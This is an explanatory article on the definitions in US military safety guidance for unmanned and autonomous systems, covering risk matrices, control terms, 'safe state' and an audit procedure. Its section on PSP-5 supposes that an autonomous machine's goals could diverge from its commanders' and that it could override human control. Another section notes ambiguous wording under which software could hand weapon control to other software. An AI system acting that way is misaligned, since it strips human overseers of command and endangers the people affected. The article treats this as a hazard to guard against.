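# Defining autonomous systems, cognitive autonomy and human control in military safety guidance

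## Military safety rules and the documents that define their terms

Military safety rules for unmanned systems are the standards, guides and policies that armed forces use to keep drones, ground robots, crewless boats and similar machines from accidentally hurting people or damaging property. Some of these rules cover all military equipment, with or without a crew. Others apply only to unmanned machines, or only to weapons that can pick their own targets, so the definitions of those categories determine which systems the rules cover. If a drone falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, its makers can skip the review required for such weapons.

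In the United States, most of the vocabulary comes from four Department of Defense documents. The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

- MIL-STD-882E is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for finding and reducing hazards in any military system.
- The 2007 guide is the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007).
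- The 2021 guide, which updates it, is the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021).
- The directive is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023.

The four documents differ in purpose and in how binding they are, and they sometimes use the same word in different senses. Even "unmanned system" is defined differently in the 2007 and 2021 guides.

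### Hazards, mishaps and risk

The Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering*, a short official overview, describes the discipline roughly as finding hazards in a design and removing them, or reducing the risk where removal is impossible. MIL-STD-882E defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap as an event or series of events that causes unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment. For example, a drone's radio link that drops out near tall buildings is a hazard, and if the drone then falls on a soldier, that is a mishap.

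A mishap must be unintentional, so a missile that destroys the enemy tank its crew aimed at has not caused one, even if people in the tank die. The 2021 guide lists five example mishaps for unmanned systems: abnormal operation, inadvertent firing, firing on unintended targets, damage to the system from its own weapon, and collision.

Risk here combines two ratings, the severity of a possible mishap and its probability. In the 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E, "catastrophic" severity means a possible death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental impact or a loss of at least $10 million, while "negligible" covers injuries that cause no lost workday and losses under $100,000. The probability levels are frequent (A), probable (B), occasional (C), remote (D) and improbable (E). "Improbable" generally means less than one chance in a million. A matrix assigns each pair of ratings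 one of four risk levels. The table below shows which probabilities lead to each level at a given severity.

| Severity of the mishap | High risk at | Serious risk at | Medium risk at | Low risk at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | A to C | D | E | – |
| 2, critical | A and B | C | D and E | – |
| 3, marginal | – | A and B | C to E | – |
| 4, negligible | – | – | A and B | C to E |

Suppose a software fault could disable the brakes of an unmanned supply truck that shares a road with soldiers on foot. The fault could kill someone, so its severity is catastrophic. If engineers expect the mishap sometime in the life of a truck, its probability is occasional. This combination of severity and probability, written 1C, gives a High risk. If a redesign makes the mishap so unlikely that engineers can assume no truck will experience it, the risk drops to 1E, which is Medium. It can go no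 lower while the hazard exists. The sixth probability level, F, is for hazards that engineers have eliminated. Doctrine, training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard to that level.

The same preference for design over instructions applies to remedies. Engineers should first try to design the hazard out, then alter the design to reduce the risk, then add engineered features that interrupt a mishap, then add warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and a program should avoid relying on them alone where a mishap could be catastrophic or critical. If human supervision is offered as a safeguard, an order that the operator must watch the screen falls into this last group because it is a procedure. A working abort function ranks higher because it is an engineered feature, although it too is useless if nobody has time to use it.

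Some risk nearly always remains. MIL-STD-882E requires an official to accept it, on record, before the program exposes people, equipment or the environment to the known hazard. The department's acquisition instructions determine which official this is. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the people who will use or face the system must also formally concur, and must hold a position at the same level as the accepting official. One system may need several acceptances, for instance one before a test and another before it goes to units in the field. If later mishap reports show that a risk is higher than previously thought, the official must accept the revised risk too.

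### How far each document binds

MIL-STD-882E binds a company through its contract. Once a solicitation or contract requires the standard, Sections 3 and 4, which contain the definitions and general requirements, are mandatory even if the contract cites no other part of it. The rest is mostly optional tasks, such as a functional hazard analysis, that the buyer can add individually. A program can tailor the severity and probability tables only with formal approval.

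The definitions in Section 3 are therefore contractually binding. The 2012 revision increased their number from 14 to 49, according to conference slides from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA). None of the 49 defines "unmanned system", "operator" or "autonomous". Autonomy appears in Section 4's scale for rating software, but engineers have to look up the other two terms in less binding documents.

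The guides are advisory. Six working groups, with members from the armed services, NASA, industry and universities, produced the 2007 guide, which "encouraged" program managers (the officials who run an acquisition) to apply it together with MIL-STD-882. The 2021 guide goes further, saying that a program should document where it follows the recommendations and where it deviates from them, with an engineering rationale, and that the authority who accepts risk should review any risk the deviations add. These provisions also use "should", so a program manager can still decline a recommendation. A recommendation becomes binding on the contractor once the program writes it into the contract.

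The directive is department policy and applies to the department's own people. Those who authorize, direct or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the rules of engagement and "weapon system safety rules", so breaking a safety rule can also violate department policy. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous affects who must approve it. With listed exceptions, an autonomous weapon system needs approval from the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The 2023 text extends that requirement to weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

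The directive has limited reach. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who briefed reporters on the 2023 reissue, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not cover science and technology work, meaning laboratory research and early field experiments. Breaking Defense, which reported the briefing, noted that even the most advanced autonomous weapons programs were still experimental at the time.

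Where the directive and the 2021 guide overlap, the directive prevails. The guide's preface states that the guide does not alter or supersede the policy on autonomy in weapons, and an unmanned system that is also an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must satisfy both that policy and system safety requirements. Because the guide predates the directive's 2023 reissue, its precept on target selection cites paragraphs 4.c and 4.d of the 2012 version. The 2023 text is numbered differently, with the weapons policies under paragraph 1.2, so a contract that copies the guide's cross-references will point to a superseded text.

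### Precepts

Both guides consist mainly of safety precepts. A precept is a general safety objective that should influence management, operation or design without dictating a solution. The 2021 guide has 36 of them, in three groups.

Nine of the precepts are programmatic, meaning they concern how the program office runs the project. Under PSP-3, for example, the office should ensure that program reviews address adherence to the precepts and any deviation from them.

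Twelve of the rules are operational and cover how the machine is used. Under OSP-10, a typical example, the operator should be able to abort the mission "if appropriate and feasible".

The other fifteen are design precepts. One of them, DSP-8, calls for an abort function that brings the system to a safe state. It illustrates how operational precepts were expected to create a need for design precepts, since an operator can abort a mission only if a designer has provided the means.

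An appendix table for each precept gives its scope, rationale, examples and detailed considerations, and is often more concrete than the precept itself. DSP-15 calls only for common controls and displays across similar functions, but its table gives the example of an abort switch that requires two independent actions in a fixed order to prevent accidental activation. An engineer could test such a switch, but wording such as "if appropriate and feasible" is much harder to test because somebody must first decide what is appropriate. The guide is also inconsistent about how strictly to follow the operational precepts, which people "should" adhere to during operation according to the main text but "must" adhere to according to the glossary.

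### Who is in control, and where the human stands

The 2007 guide had a single term, "authorized entity", for whoever or whatever directs the machine. Its authors expected that a human controller might one day "no longer be a valid assumption". The 2021 guide separates command from control and uses three terms:

- A command entity is a human with the authority to command the system, who can appoint a control entity and withdraw or transfer that authority.
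- A control entity is the human or software that a command entity has authorized to control the system.
- An operator is a control entity that is human.

Requiring the operator's consent to an action involves a person in the decision, but requiring the control entity's consent does not necessarily do so, because a control entity may be a program.

Engineers, officials and journalists also talk about a "loop", meaning the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. The 2021 guide pairs each loop term with an operating mode. With a human in the loop (semi-autonomous), the operator can approve important decisions before the machine carries them out. With a human on the loop (supervised autonomous), the machine acts without waiting for approval, but the operator can stop it. With a human outside the loop (fully autonomous), the machine can carry out its mission without human intervention.

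The terms are useful but imprecise. In the guide, approval can mean a real-time decision or advance approval of a set of targets, so a human "in the loop" may have finished deciding well before the weapon fires. The modes also apply to single functions in the guide. The same aircraft could navigate with the human outside the loop and fire only with the human in it, so a single label for the whole aircraft would hide the difference.

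Company descriptions add to the confusion. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) discusses the Altius, a drone that its maker, Anduril, has marketed with an "operator on the loop". In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on whether to engage, which would put the human in the loop. Both descriptions may be honest if the first refers to what the drone can do and the second to how its users operate it. A safety requirement has to specify which of these it governs, and the loop terms are too imprecise to do that.

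### Current versions

The edition of MIL-STD-882E in force is the 2012 text with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists it as active and most current, and a Department of the Air Force (2026) safety supplement dated 1 May 2026 still cites MIL-STD-882E.

Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm to the standard. Hales (2023) explained in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the change implemented part of a Pentagon plan to protect civilians, which called for safety reviews to consider features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. The new definition covers civilian deaths, injuries and damage that result from military operations during hostilities. Unlike the definition of a mishap, it does not require the harm to be unintentional. Change 1 also put the general requirements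 into contractually binding language. It replaced the reference to one acquisition instruction, DoDI 5000.02, with one to the whole 5000 series, so the officials who accept risk may be identified in a different instruction from the one cited in the 2012 text.

A larger revision has been slow. US law requires agencies to use non-government standards where practical, so a Pentagon working group first looked for one that could replace the military standard. Hales reported that the group identified 31 candidates, found one worth a full evaluation and rejected it in December 2022, partly because it lacked a mandatory risk matrix and binding language. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that the group's technical experts had found 62 gaps in the existing standard by October 2024. A successor, MIL-STD-882F, was then only planned and still needed further approvals.

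The 2021 guide is the August edition on the website of the Pentagon's research and engineering office, and a program should check there for a later edition before writing the guide into a contract. Checking for a new version of the directive is more urgent, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year afterwards, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes. The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, so a requirement that cites "the directive" without a year could now be ambiguous.

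| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 September 2004 | A Department of Defense memorandum makes the earlier standard, MIL-STD-882D, compulsory in all developmental and sustaining engineering |
| 27 June 2007 | The department publishes the 2007 guide |
| 11 May 2012 | MIL-STD-882E supersedes MIL-STD-882D |
| 21 November 2012 | The department issues the directive |
| August 2021 | The 2021 guide updates the 2007 guide |
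| 25 January 2023 | The department announces the reissued directive, as Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported |
| 27 September 2023 | Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E adds civilian harm |
| 5 June 2026 | NSPM-11 orders an update of the directive within 90 days |

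## Finding missing and conflicting definitions in a safety guide

A program that follows the Department of Defense's 2021 guide must review all 36 precepts and decide which apply to its machine. The safety team then writes requirements based on those precepts into the contract and specifications, and presents any deviations for approval at the first major program review. If the program tailors the precepts, the tailored set becomes the baseline for later major reviews. An unclear word that gets through the first review will probably remain at the critical design review, when changing the design costs more.

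### Four ways a definition can fail

The simplest failure is a missing definition. The 2021 guide recommends limits on every safety-significant "autonomous function", such as how long it may run and over how large an area, but its glossary doesn't define the term. The contractor has to define it, and a narrow definition saves money because each function it covers requires extra design and testing. A reviewer who thinks the contractor's list of functions is too short has no definition in the guide to cite.

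Even when a guide defines a term, the definition can cover the wrong machines. The Department of Defense's 2007 guide excluded missiles and their submunitions from its class of unmanned systems, but the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the directive, applied to guided munitions that can independently select and discriminate targets. A program building such a munition could correctly conclude that the guide did not apply to it. The general safety standard would still apply, but the program would not bring the guide's precepts to its review or record deviations from them, so the reviewers might never notice the omission.

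The 2007 and 2021 editions of the guide swap the meanings of "safety-significant" and "safety-related". In the 2007 edition, a "safety-significant" item is, roughly, one whose failure contributes to a death or serious injury without causing it directly, and "safety-related" is the umbrella term for safety-critical and safety-significant items. In the 2021 edition, "safety-significant" is the umbrella term and includes everything safety-critical. If a supplier reuses a steering unit along with paperwork written under the 2007 edition, the list of safety-significant software could leave out the safety-critical functions, which are the most dangerous, and reviewers could approve the list believing it was complete.

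Some definitions are too vague for people to decide whether a given case falls under them. According to the 2021 guide's table for DSP-4, AI functionality cannot control the systems that fire weapons or release other hazardous energy. The glossary describes AI by traits such as recognizing patterns, planning and solving problems, but does not specify how many of these traits software needs or to what degree. Software that compares radar returns with a stored library recognizes patterns, so a reviewer can call it AI, while the contractor can call it ordinary signal processing. Both readings fit the definition, so the decision might depend on who is on the review panel.

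Officials who write requirements can get the rules wrong too. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then division chief for capabilities and requirements at the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes the remark and calls it simply wrong. The 2012 directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and let senior officials approve weapons outside its routine categories. Requirements based on Pelini's reading would rule out designs that the policy allowed.

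### The gap review of the 2007 guide

The Pentagon's own specialists found the vocabulary of the 2007 guide inadequate. *Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems* (Demmick, 2015) presented the first results of a review that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had funded, with participants from the Navy, Army and Air Force. Michael Demmick worked at the Navy's ordnance safety office and later chaired the team that updated the guide. The briefing gave four reasons for updating it: technical progress on autonomy, the 2012 directive, international discussion of lethal autonomous weapons, and a 2012 report on autonomy by the Defense Science Board, which advises the department.

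The reviewers sorted the gaps they found into critical, substantial and administrative ones. Six were critical:

1. "Diverging & Missing Definitions": the guide's definition of an unmanned system diverged from policy, and several other terms had no definition.
2. "Authorized Entity Controls": the guide allowed autonomous systems to take over any function, and nothing in it ensured a human in the loop at any level.
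3. "Flexible Autonomy": the guide lacked advice on designing machines whose autonomy people can raise or lower after deployment without reprogramming.
4. "Fail Safe Autonomy": too few precepts dealt with how an autonomous system should detect and respond to anomalies, such as corrupted data or a successful hack.
5. "Autonomous Function V&V": there was no guidance on verification and validation (checking that a system meets its specification and does what its users need) beyond the existing methods for software.
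6. "Artificial Intelligence": the precepts assumed software that moves through pre-programmed steps in a fixed order, and AI could make that order unpredictable.

Demmick listed eight missing terms under the first heading: "autonomous system", "semi-autonomous system", "autonomous function", "cognitive autonomy", "LAWS", "LARS", "Human Control" and "Human Judgment". LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems, the subject of talks at the United Nations. LARS apparently refers to lethal autonomous robotic systems. Demmick noted on the slide that the list was based on preliminary research.

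The stated aim was for people to interpret and apply the safety guidance as department policy intended, while staying "mindful of international influences and potential backlash". The second part is more a diplomatic concern than an engineering one. Presumably the reviewers worried that foreign governments or campaigners would read an imprecise phrase in a safety guide as a statement of what the United States planned to build.

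The list changed little after that. Demmick (2016), in *Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems*, repeated the eight terms but changed the remedy. It was now to obtain or develop definitions as appropriate, rather than to rewrite the guide's opening section with the best available ones. Alex (2018) added "and more" to the list and dropped the mention of a backlash in *Unmanned System Safety Precepts*, a later briefing given on Demmick's behalf.

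The description of the second gap changed between versions. In 2015 and 2016, the aim was to give unmanned systems "human judgment that is appropriate and meaningful". Alex's version replaced "human judgment" with "Human Control". Both phrases were on the list of undefined terms, and the reviewers did not explain the substitution. The two are not equivalent, because a person can make an informed judgment before launch and then have no means of stopping the weapon.

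*Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Demmick and Fornoff, 2018) reports the team's conclusion, "Taxonomy gap bigger / more central than expected", and adds that terminology and definitions must align for guidance to be effective. The slides give no count of faulty terms and no method, so the conclusion is the team's opinion, not a measurement. It is plausible, because several of the other critical gaps depend on the vocabulary. For instance, nobody can write a test method for autonomous functions without first deciding which functions are autonomous. The slides also report that the updated guide had filled critical gaps in AI, autonomy, and verification and validation, but they don't list definitions among the filled gaps.

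### What was really missing

One of the six working groups behind the 2007 guide dealt with definitions and common taxonomy. The guide's opening section described consistent terminology as "critical" because unmanned systems involve all the armed services as well as contractors, universities and safety organizations. Its long glossary defines "autonomous", "autonomy", "fully autonomous" and "semi-autonomous". All four definitions come from a 2004 glossary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

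Two of the eight terms on Demmick's list, "autonomous system" and "semi-autonomous system", were missing only as phrases. A reader could have worked out a rough meaning from the guide's entries for the adjectives, but those entries exclude very little. An "autonomous" machine receives its mission from a human and accomplishes it "with or without further" interaction, which could describe a drone that a pilot corrects every few seconds as well as one that flies alone. A "semi-autonomous" one requires "various levels" of interaction. These two terms needed sharper definitions, while the other six needed definitions written from scratch.

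The table shows which terms have an entry of their own in each guide's glossary.

| Term | 2007 guide | 2021 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Present | Absent |
| Autonomy | Present | Absent |
| Semi-autonomous | Present | Present |
| Supervised autonomous | Absent | Present |
| Fully autonomous | Present | Present |
| Autonomous system | Absent | Absent |
| Autonomous function | Absent | Absent |
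| Cognitive autonomy | Absent | Absent |
| Human control | Absent | Absent |
| Human judgment | Absent | Absent |
| Lethal autonomous weapon systems | Absent | Absent |
| Positive control | Present | Absent |
| Safe state | Present | Present |

The update added the supervised mode but none of the six terms that had been missing entirely. It also removed entries and cut the glossary from more than 20 pages to three. Unlike the 2007 glossary, the new one does not give a source for each definition.

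Some of the deleted definitions covered terms that precepts still use. The 2021 guide's OSP-12 calls for "positive and active control" while one operator hands the machine over to another. The 2007 guide had defined positive control as seven functions, from the issue of a valid command to notification that the machine has executed it. An engineer could check each function, so a program that needs the term may do best to copy the 2007 definition into its contract.

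A missing definition is a fault only where the guide relies on the term. None of the guide's 36 precepts mentions human judgment or lethal autonomous weapon systems, so the lack of definitions for these terms matters little to a program that uses only the guide. A program that must also satisfy the directive will need a definition of human judgment from another source.

The missing entries for human control and cognitive autonomy do more harm, because the 2021 guide's table for PSP-5 uses both terms. It forbids the machine from ever overriding human control. It also names cognitive autonomy as one of three aspects of a design that could make the machine's goals diverge from those of the humans, and leaves it to the program to ensure that humans keep command if that happens. A program cannot show that its design lacks cognitive autonomy, or that it has dealt with it, without knowing what the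 term means. The closest glossary entry to human control, "UxS command and control" (UxS is the guide's abbreviation for unmanned system), covers a command entity's exercise of authority and direction, but not whether a person can stop the machine in time.

### Two meanings of "safe state"

Under Section 2.2 of the 2021 guide, a system is in a safe state if its risk is acceptable given what it is doing and where. For example, a system with armed weapons is not in a safe state during transport, but while engaging a target it is in a safe state for everyone except the enemy. The guide's glossary, however, defines a safe state as one in which a system "can perform no harm to humans, or other entities".

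Under the glossary's definition, a drone with an armed missile is never in a safe state. Arguably no drone in flight is, since it could fall on someone. Yet the table for OSP-3 requires the system to be in a safe state before it performs operations, so a strict reading of the glossary would forbid every armed mission. Section 2.2 defines the term too loosely. DSP-8 calls for an abort function that brings the machine to a safe state, and under section 2.2 a contractor could argue that a drone meets this precept when it aborts an attack and circles with its weapon still armed, if someone judges the risk acceptable. The same drone would fail the abort test under the glossary's definition.

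An example in the guide's table for DSP-11, which covers safety-significant failures, shows why the definition of a safe state matters. After a steering cable snapped, an unmanned boat went into its preset safe state and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. This does not meet the glossary's definition, because a spinning boat can still hit a swimmer or another vessel, though the risk might be acceptable on an empty stretch of sea. The guide suggests a remote shut-off switch as an alternative design.

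The 2007 guide used the acceptable-risk wording in both its text and its glossary, so the conflict arose during the update. That wording is better for a contract because it matches MIL-STD-882E, in which officials accept the risk that remains after engineers have reduced it, and because almost no vehicle could meet a standard of no possible harm. To make "acceptable" specific, the program should list the states that count as safe in each operating situation, such as storage, transit, attack, abort and recovery, and record who accepted the remaining risk. If maintenance crews need a state in which the machine cannot hurt them, it should have a separate name, such as "inert state".

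The same kind of comparison reveals a conflict over who may delegate control. In the 2021 guide's glossary, only the human command entity can authorize a control entity or transfer that authority. The introduction also gives these powers to the control entity, which may be software. Under that wording, one program could transfer control of a weapon to another without human involvement. The table for PSP-8 adds a further inconsistency by describing the command entity as whatever "exercises immediate control" over the machine. The 2007 guide used that phrase for its older term, "authorized entity", so the editors appear to have carried it over to the wrong new term. A contract should follow the glossary here, because it keeps the power to delegate with a human.

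### References to a canceled directive

A definition can also fail because it depends on another document that has since changed. The 2021 guide cites paragraphs 4.c and 4.d of the 2012 directive in its tables for DSP-14, which limits the targets that autonomy may select and engage, and OSP-8, which covers consent to fire. These references are outdated because the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) canceled the 2012 text and reversed the order of the two paragraphs. The guide's reference list cites the 2012 version "as amended", which covers the administrative changes of 2017 but not a replacement.

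| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that do not need senior review | 4.c | 1.2.d |
| Weapons that need senior approval | 4.d | 1.2.c |

An editor who updates the references by matching the letters, changing 4.c to 1.2.c and 4.d to 1.2.d, will therefore reverse the rule. The requirement's reference to the exempt weapons would then point to the paragraph on senior approval.

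Updating the paragraph numbers does not preserve the old rule, because the text of the paragraphs also changed. The 2023 directive exempts from senior approval operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels against materiel targets (objects, not people). The corresponding exemption in the 2012 directive covered only the defense of crewed installations and platforms. A supervised gun that protects a crewless ship from incoming missiles could therefore need senior approval under the 2012 directive but not under the 2023 one.

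The list of exemptions in paragraph 1.2.d of the 2023 directive also omits a rule that was in paragraph 4.c of the 2012 directive. That rule required that, if communications fail, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The 2021 guide's table for DSP-14 has a similar rule, but only as a "should". A program that wants the rule to bind the contractor should write it out in full in the contract and not rely on a paragraph number, because the update of the directive that NSPM-11 ordered in June 2026 could move the paragraphs again.

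### An audit procedure

A small team can run the following check on a guide or a draft contract before the first major review. At least one member should come from outside the program, since people who have worked together for years tend to share unwritten definitions.

1. List every term that decides whether a requirement applies or whether the design meets it. Include terms from tables, figures and examples, where "cognitive autonomy" and the stray use of "command entity" appear.
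2. Look up each term in the contract, MIL-STD-882E, the directive and the guide. Copy out every definition found, with the document, edition and page. Search the body of each document as well as its glossary, or conflicts like the one over "safe state" will stay hidden.
3. Mark the terms that have no definition and those that have more than one. Ignore a missing definition if no requirement uses the term.
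4. Test each remaining definition on real cases: one that clearly belongs, one that clearly does not, and two or three that are doubtful. Have two people classify them separately. If they disagree, the definition needs more work.
5. Compare what the definition covers with the hazard that the requirement addresses. Look especially for machines that could cause the same mishap but fall outside the definition.
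6. Open every document that the requirement cites, confirm that the edition is still in force, and read the cited paragraph. Matching the numbers is not enough.
7. Write the chosen definitions into the contract and state which document prevails in a conflict. Record departures from the guide, with the engineering reason, for approval at the first major review.
8. Repeat the check whenever one of the cited documents changes, or when the program reuses a component that a supplier documented under an older edition.

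## Deciding what counts as an unmanned system

Before a program can apply the precepts, it has to decide whether its machine is an unmanned system. A study for the Department of Defense's 2007 guide compared the guide's 30 precepts with more than 115 policies, standards and other documents, and found 12 precepts that no department or service policy addressed. These included the precepts on accepting only valid commands, aborting an operation and recovering the machine safely. The decision mattered because designers of a machine outside the definition had no specific policy to follow on these points, although the machine still had to meet the general safety standard.

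### The 2007 definition, clause by clause

The definition in section 1.1 of the 2007 guide has seven parts:

- The machine is electro-mechanical and can "exert its power" to carry out the missions it was designed for.
- It has no human operator aboard.
- The class includes "manned systems that can be fully or partially operated in an autonomous mode".
- The machine "is designed to return or be recoverable".
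- It may be mobile or stationary, and its control station counts as part of it.
- Missiles, rockets and their submunitions, and artillery are outside the class.
- Unmanned ground vehicles, aircraft, underwater vehicles and surface vessels are inside it, and so are unattended munitions and unattended ground sensors.

The electro-mechanical clause excludes very little, because the guide's glossary counts even a computer as electro-mechanical. The clauses on crew and recovery matter more, but they don't combine into a workable definition. Section 1.1 joins them with "and", and the glossary calls them "three common characteristics". If a machine must have all three, an ordinary reconnaissance drone doesn't qualify as unmanned, because it isn't a manned system with an autonomous mode. But if one is enough, even an army truck with a driver qualifies, because its owners expect it back.

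The sensible reading is that an unmanned system must be recoverable, and must either have no operator aboard or be a crewed machine with an autonomous mode. This also fits the preface, which encourages managers of "unmanned variants of manned systems" to use the guide. A contract that copies the definition should include the missing "or".

The recovery clause had a safety reason. A machine that has been out of sight can come back damaged, contaminated or with a hazardous device attached, which endangers the people who collect it. "Vehicle loss" was also one of the guide's nine top-level mishaps, a category that makes sense only for a machine its owners want back. But a machine that never returns can still act on a false command or attack the wrong people, and the clause exempts it from every precept, including the many unrelated to recovery.

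Other entries in the same glossary contradict the clause. They describe unmanned aerial and ground vehicles as "expendable or recoverable", so an expendable drone is an unmanned aerial vehicle but not an unmanned system. Unattended munitions are a similar case, because a munition that works as intended usually destroys itself, although soldiers can collect one that has not fired.

Section 1.1 names ground sensors, but the glossary's version of the definition replaces both unattended items with "unattended systems". Its entry for that term covers passive, unpowered and even crewed devices, which have little or no power of their own to "exert". A contract that cites the 2007 definition should therefore specify which version applies, section 1.1's or the glossary's.

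The glossary excludes cruise missiles from its definition of an unmanned aerial vehicle only by name. Under that definition, the vehicle is powered, gets its lift from aerodynamic forces, flies itself or under remote control, and may carry a lethal payload. A cruise missile can have all of these features, so an engineer with a new winged, expendable weapon can't tell from the entry whether it is an unmanned aerial vehicle or a missile. The exclusion list omits torpedoes, although the guide elsewhere groups them with missiles, bombs and bullets.

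### Where the definition diverges from policy

The gap review found that the 2007 definition diverged from policy but did not name the policy. It is most likely the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, which the reviewers cited as one reason for updating the guide. The directive's glossary defines a platform as unmanned if the human operator is not physically aboard, whether the platform operates on land, on or under water, in the air or in space.

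The two definitions differ in three ways:

- **Recovery.** The directive's definition has no recovery clause, so a platform that makes a single trip can still be unmanned.
- **Crewed machines.** Under the directive, a truck with a self-driving mode is unmanned only while its operator is somewhere else. The 2007 guide includes it even with a driver in the seat. The directive has no need to stretch the word, because it covers weapon functions on manned and unmanned platforms alike.
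- **Munitions.** The directive lists platforms, munitions and submunitions as separate things. The 2007 guide puts unattended munitions inside its class of unmanned systems and missiles outside it.

The joint military dictionary is another possible match for the reviewers' complaint. The 2007 guide took its entry for unmanned aerial vehicles from the dictionary as amended to March 2006, including the words "expendable or recoverable", which no longer agreed with official vocabulary when the guide came out. But the dictionary is a weaker match because its entry covers only aircraft and agrees with the guide about cruise missiles and artillery projectiles.

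### The 2021 replacement

The Department of Defense's 2021 guide replaced all of this with one test. It defines an unmanned system (UxS) as one with the subsystems needed to "operate partially or fully independent of human command and control". The system does so "within specified constraints" and "in any tactical or operational domain".

The new wording removes the contradictions over crew and recovery. A truck with a self-driving mode counts as an unmanned system even when someone is sitting in it, because the definition depends on what the machine can do. The definition now includes one-way machines, and the precepts have been adjusted to suit them. The 2007 guide called for safe recovery of every unmanned system, but DSP-12, which replaces that requirement, adds "if recovery is intended". OSP-7 allows operators to set self-destruction or disposal zones as alternative recovery points.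 The example mishaps no longer include vehicle loss.

The change also has drawbacks. Once fired, a guided missile steers itself within set limits, so the definition, read literally, would make it an unmanned system. This is probably unintended, since an example in the table for DSP-4 treats missiles as something that a drone carries. The definition also sets no lower limit on "partially". A crewed aircraft with an autopilot operates partly without human control, yet PSP-7 treats manned systems as a separate group that unmanned ones may work alongside. Because the definition no longer requires a physical machine, a mission-planning program might also fit it.

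The most serious problem concerns vehicles that work only by remote control. Such a vehicle does nothing without an operator's command, so it doesn't meet the definition's requirement of at least partial independence from human control. One of the guide's examples, under PSP-8, is an unmanned ground vehicle that loses communications, keeps rolling down a slope and hits people or other vehicles. To prevent this, PSP-8 and DSP-11 call for the vehicle to put itself into a safe state. The definition covers a vehicle that can do this, because it is partly independent, but may exclude one that can't. The precepts would then not apply to vehicles that lack the safety feature they call for.

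The definition also no longer mentions the control station. A machine doesn't need an operator's console to act independently, so a contractor could argue that the console is not part of the system. Several precepts depend on the console, including DSP-15 on common controls and displays. A smaller problem is that the definition allows for systems that operate "fully" independent of human command, while Section 3.3.2 of the guide states that "No UxS is fully autonomous".

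### Five machines under three definitions

The table uses the sensible reading of the 2007 definition and a literal reading of the 2021 one. The directive's column shows whether the machine is an "unmanned platform", not whether the directive's weapons policy applies to it.

| Machine | 2007 guide | 2012 directive | 2021 guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable surveillance drone | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it can fly any part of its mission by itself |
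| One-way attack drone | No, because it is not recoverable | Yes, unless it counts as a munition | Yes, unless a pilot steers it all the way |
| Truck that people can drive or that can run itself | Yes, with or without a driver | Only with no operator aboard | Yes, with or without a driver |
| Homing torpedo | No, because it is not recoverable | Probably not, since "munition" fits it better | Yes |
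| Unattended ground sensor | Yes, by name, although one that nobody can recover fails the recovery clause | Unclear, because the directive does not define "platform" | Yes, if it works without commands |

**The surveillance drone** is subject to all the precepts in either guide. In the 2021 edition, the precepts that affect it most are probably those on the secure control link (PSP-8), the safe state after a failure (DSP-11) and safe recovery (DSP-12). Most of the weapons precepts are irrelevant to an unarmed drone, but DSP-4 could still apply because it also covers lasers and harmful radio emissions. On a literal reading, none of the precepts would apply to a model with no automatic functions.

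None of the 30 precepts in the 2007 guide applies to the one-way attack drone, including the one that required two independent messages, in the right order, before a weapon could fire. Under the 2021 guide, the drone is subject to the precepts on consent to fire (OSP-8), on aborting (OSP-10 and DSP-8) and on attacking only targets that an authorized human has defined in advance (DSP-14).

Two of the 2021 precepts suit a one-way drone badly. DSP-5 calls for a design that prevents the machine from firing a weapon into its own structure, but this drone works by blowing itself up. The table for DSP-12 covers the return of a machine with unused and possibly armed weapons. The precept seems not to apply, because nobody plans to recover the drone, but if the operator aborts the attack, the drone still has to go somewhere with a live warhead. The program should decide whether the drone then lands,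 ditches or destroys itself, and should apply DSP-12 if people will have to collect it.

In the 2007 guide, 22 of the 30 precepts carry an asterisk, which means that they apply to manned systems too. If the program classed the truck as manned, the other eight would not apply to it. Those eight include the precepts on valid commands (DSP-2), contingencies for safety-critical failures (DSP-16) and treating the machine as unsafe until someone verifies a safe state (OSP-2). The 2021 guide has no asterisks, so whether any of its 36 precepts apply depends on the classification.

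The directive's test would work poorly as a safety definition for this truck. The truck would stop counting as an unmanned system whenever its operator climbed in, even though a fault could switch on the self-driving mode while the operator was in the cab. The 2021 guide's DSP-7 covers such hazardous mode changes. If the self-driving equipment is a kit added to an older truck, the table for DSP-11 also advises designers to consider faults in the original vehicle that are hard to detect through the kit.

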